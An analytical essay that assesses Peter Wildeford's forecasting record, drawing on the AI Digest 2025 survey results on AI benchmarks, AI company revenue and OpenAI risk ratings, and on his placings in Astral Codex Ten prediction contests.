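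*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes eleven optional questions, which people could answer from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Five were about the best score any AI would reach on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its published ratings of how dangerous its models were. The other two were about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls.

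| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
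| Americans naming technology | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises cybersecurity risk to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises model autonomy risk to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises weapons risk to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises persuasion risk to high | Medium | 40% | No result |

Epoch AI concluded that the group was mostly right about benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The verdict on benchmarks is a little generous. Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the group's miss to nearly 13 points. The median FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were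 about 10 points too high.

Some of the misses came from out-of-date starting levels. AI Digest told entrants that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Entrants expected a 27-point rise, and the same rise from 45% would have halved their miss. The revenue baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Someone who followed AI companies closely, as Wildeford does for a living, had a good chance of noticing such errors, which would have improved their score without any special forecasting skill.

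On the three resolved OpenAI questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but the organisers eventually resolved it as "yes". With so few questions, a decision like this can change people's rankings.

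### What 14th place shows

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. The organisers don't explain the formula in their accounts of the results. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher being better. That lopsided range suggests a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily, as the logarithmic score does. Only 111 of the 317 people who forecast revenue also gave a usable 80% range, so the method must have been able to score a median on its own.

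Wildeford published his forecasts, but the organisers don't compare them with the outcomes in their accounts. His rank alone doesn't show whether he did well on benchmarks and badly on revenue, or the reverse.

Two other entrants' ranks suggest that Wildeford answered after the o3 announcement. Jonas Vollmer of AI Futures Project came 10th overall and eighth among the 275 people who answered after it. His colleague Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th in that group. So only two people who answered before the announcement finished in the top 16, and both finished above Vollmer. One was Cotra, who answered about a week before it. If both organisations used the same leaderboard, Wildeford's 14th place overall means that he answered after the announcement and came 12th in that group.

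That is still a good result, but luck probably contributed a lot. Only ten questions had an outcome, and scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, the best guess is that someone who comes 12th of 275 is at about the 89th percentile of the group in skill.

A forecaster can also rank high despite a large miss if most other people made the same one. Cotra's revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low, but the median forecast was even lower, so the miss probably did little harm to Cotra's rank. Cotra first blamed misreading the question as being about total revenue for the year, which did come to about $17 billion. But Cotra then realised that the forecast must have come from multiplying AI Digest's baseline, by about 3.8. A friend thought that baseline was too low. Multiplying the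 friend's figure of $6.4 billion by 3.8 gives about $24 billion, so the baseline explains roughly half the error.

The entrants were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_, 2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to suggest the survey to "AI public intellectuals". Nearly three-quarters of entrants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These entrants were probably harder to beat than the general public, but they were overconfident about revenue, where their 80% ranges contained the outcome only 58% of the time.

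### Wildeford's record in general contests

Wildeford is better known for general forecasting contests, in which AI is one subject among several. His clearest record is in the yearly contest run by Scott Alexander's blog:

| Contest | Wildeford's place | Entrants | Share of the field | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20th | 508 | top 3.9% | 71 |
| 2023, Blind Mode | 65th | about 3,300 | top 2.0% | 50 |
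| 2023, Full Mode | 12th | 460 | top 2.6% | 50 |
| 2025 | 1st | 2,975 | top 0.03% | 36 |

The 2022 result comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023). The scorers used a logarithmic rule that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) explains the two modes. In Blind Mode, people could spend at most five minutes on each question. In Full Mode, they could take as long as they liked, consult prediction markets and read all the Blind Mode forecasts. The scorer used Metaculus's scoring function for both modes. Metaculus has hosted the contest since 2024.

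Wildeford's consistency is more impressive than his win. Alexander checked how the top 15 forecasters of 2022 did the next year, and the five who entered again finished at the 88th percentile on average. He concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their success to luck. Wildeford just missed the top 15 in 2022, finished around the 98th percentile in 2023 and won two years later, which an average forecaster would almost never do.

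But Metaculus's pooled forecast did even better than Wildeford in 2023, scoring at the 99.5th percentile.

Taking risks can also help a forecaster finish first. Ryan Kupyn, who won in 2022, admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each forecast, reasoning that last place was no worse than second. Kupyn thought others were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and made riskier forecasts about inflation and share prices that fit an invasion. There is no sign that Wildeford took this approach in 2025, and his steady results in earlier years make it less likely that one lucky gamble explains his success.

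### Whether this skill carries over to AI

The 2022 and 2023 questions that Alexander discusses cover subjects such as war, elections, inflation and bitcoin, not AI. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) lists AI as one of four main subjects, along with US politics, international relations and culture. If the 36 questions were split evenly, about nine would be on AI, too few to have decided the contest on their own.

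Some AI questions are also weak tests of forecasting skill. For the 2024 contest, RyanBeck (2024) wrote *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* The crowd gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. A forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who said 10% gets 0.01, so even a fairly poor forecast barely worsens a forecaster's score.

A more basic reason for doubt is that forecasters can often do well on yearly questions about politics by assuming that little will change. One of the top forecasters of 2022 credited their success to this, and an interview about Wildeford's own strategy is headlined "Nothing Ever Happens". The same assumption can be badly wrong for AI, where the combined revenue of three companies grew almost fivefold in 2025. Wildeford doesn't seem to make this mistake, though, since his forecast for Claude 4.5 assumed that the existing trend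 would continue.

Other good general forecasters haven't had a clear advantage on AI. Todd found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated recent progress most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts from a survey that began in April 2026. For the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, the medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for AI experts and 3 for the public. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would reach eight hours. Superforecasters expected it in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

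This makes the AI Digest result important despite its small size. If none of Wildeford's skill carried over to AI, he would have had about a 3% chance of finishing in the top 14.

### Titles and rankings

Descriptions of Wildeford often leave out what he was ranked on. In September 2025, he announced an interview with The Oracle, published by the prediction market Polymarket, under the headline "#3 Top Forecaster". The headline gives no platform, period or number of competitors, and "#3" could mean the third interview in a series. His Bluesky profile at the time called him a "Globally ranked top 20 forecaster". His mentor page at MATS places him in the top 20 on Metaculus but gives no period or scoring rule. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* introduces him as "a top AI forecaster", a description best supported by the AI Digest survey.

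The 2025 win is the most likely basis for calling Wildeford a "world champion forecaster", but the phrase exaggerates what he won. He won an open online contest, and each top finisher received about $100, according to Astral Codex Ten. Two bots came 9th and 11th, which suggests that careful use of public information helps a lot on these questions.

Wildeford was outside the top 1% of this contest in both 2022 and 2023. Alexander said that Wildeford "regularly makes the top 20 or so".

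### Taylor's review and the 2026 survey

Jessica Taylor's yearly review of AI predictions on LessWrong has not yet graded any of Wildeford's. *2025 in AI predictions* lists his prediction of a one-gigawatt data centre before mid-2026 among forecasts that were still open. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, judging one correct, one partially correct and ten false to some degree. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample, and only one of the twelve came with a numerical probability. If Taylor later grades Wildeford's prediction, that single grade will add little to the survey result.

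AI Futures Project helped create a second AI Digest survey, covering 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* shows that one question is about how quickly METR's time horizons double. That question would be a good test of Wildeford's habit of projecting trends, but it is unclear whether he entered. Entries closed on 25 January 2026, and the METR question will resolve on the evidence available on 31 December.
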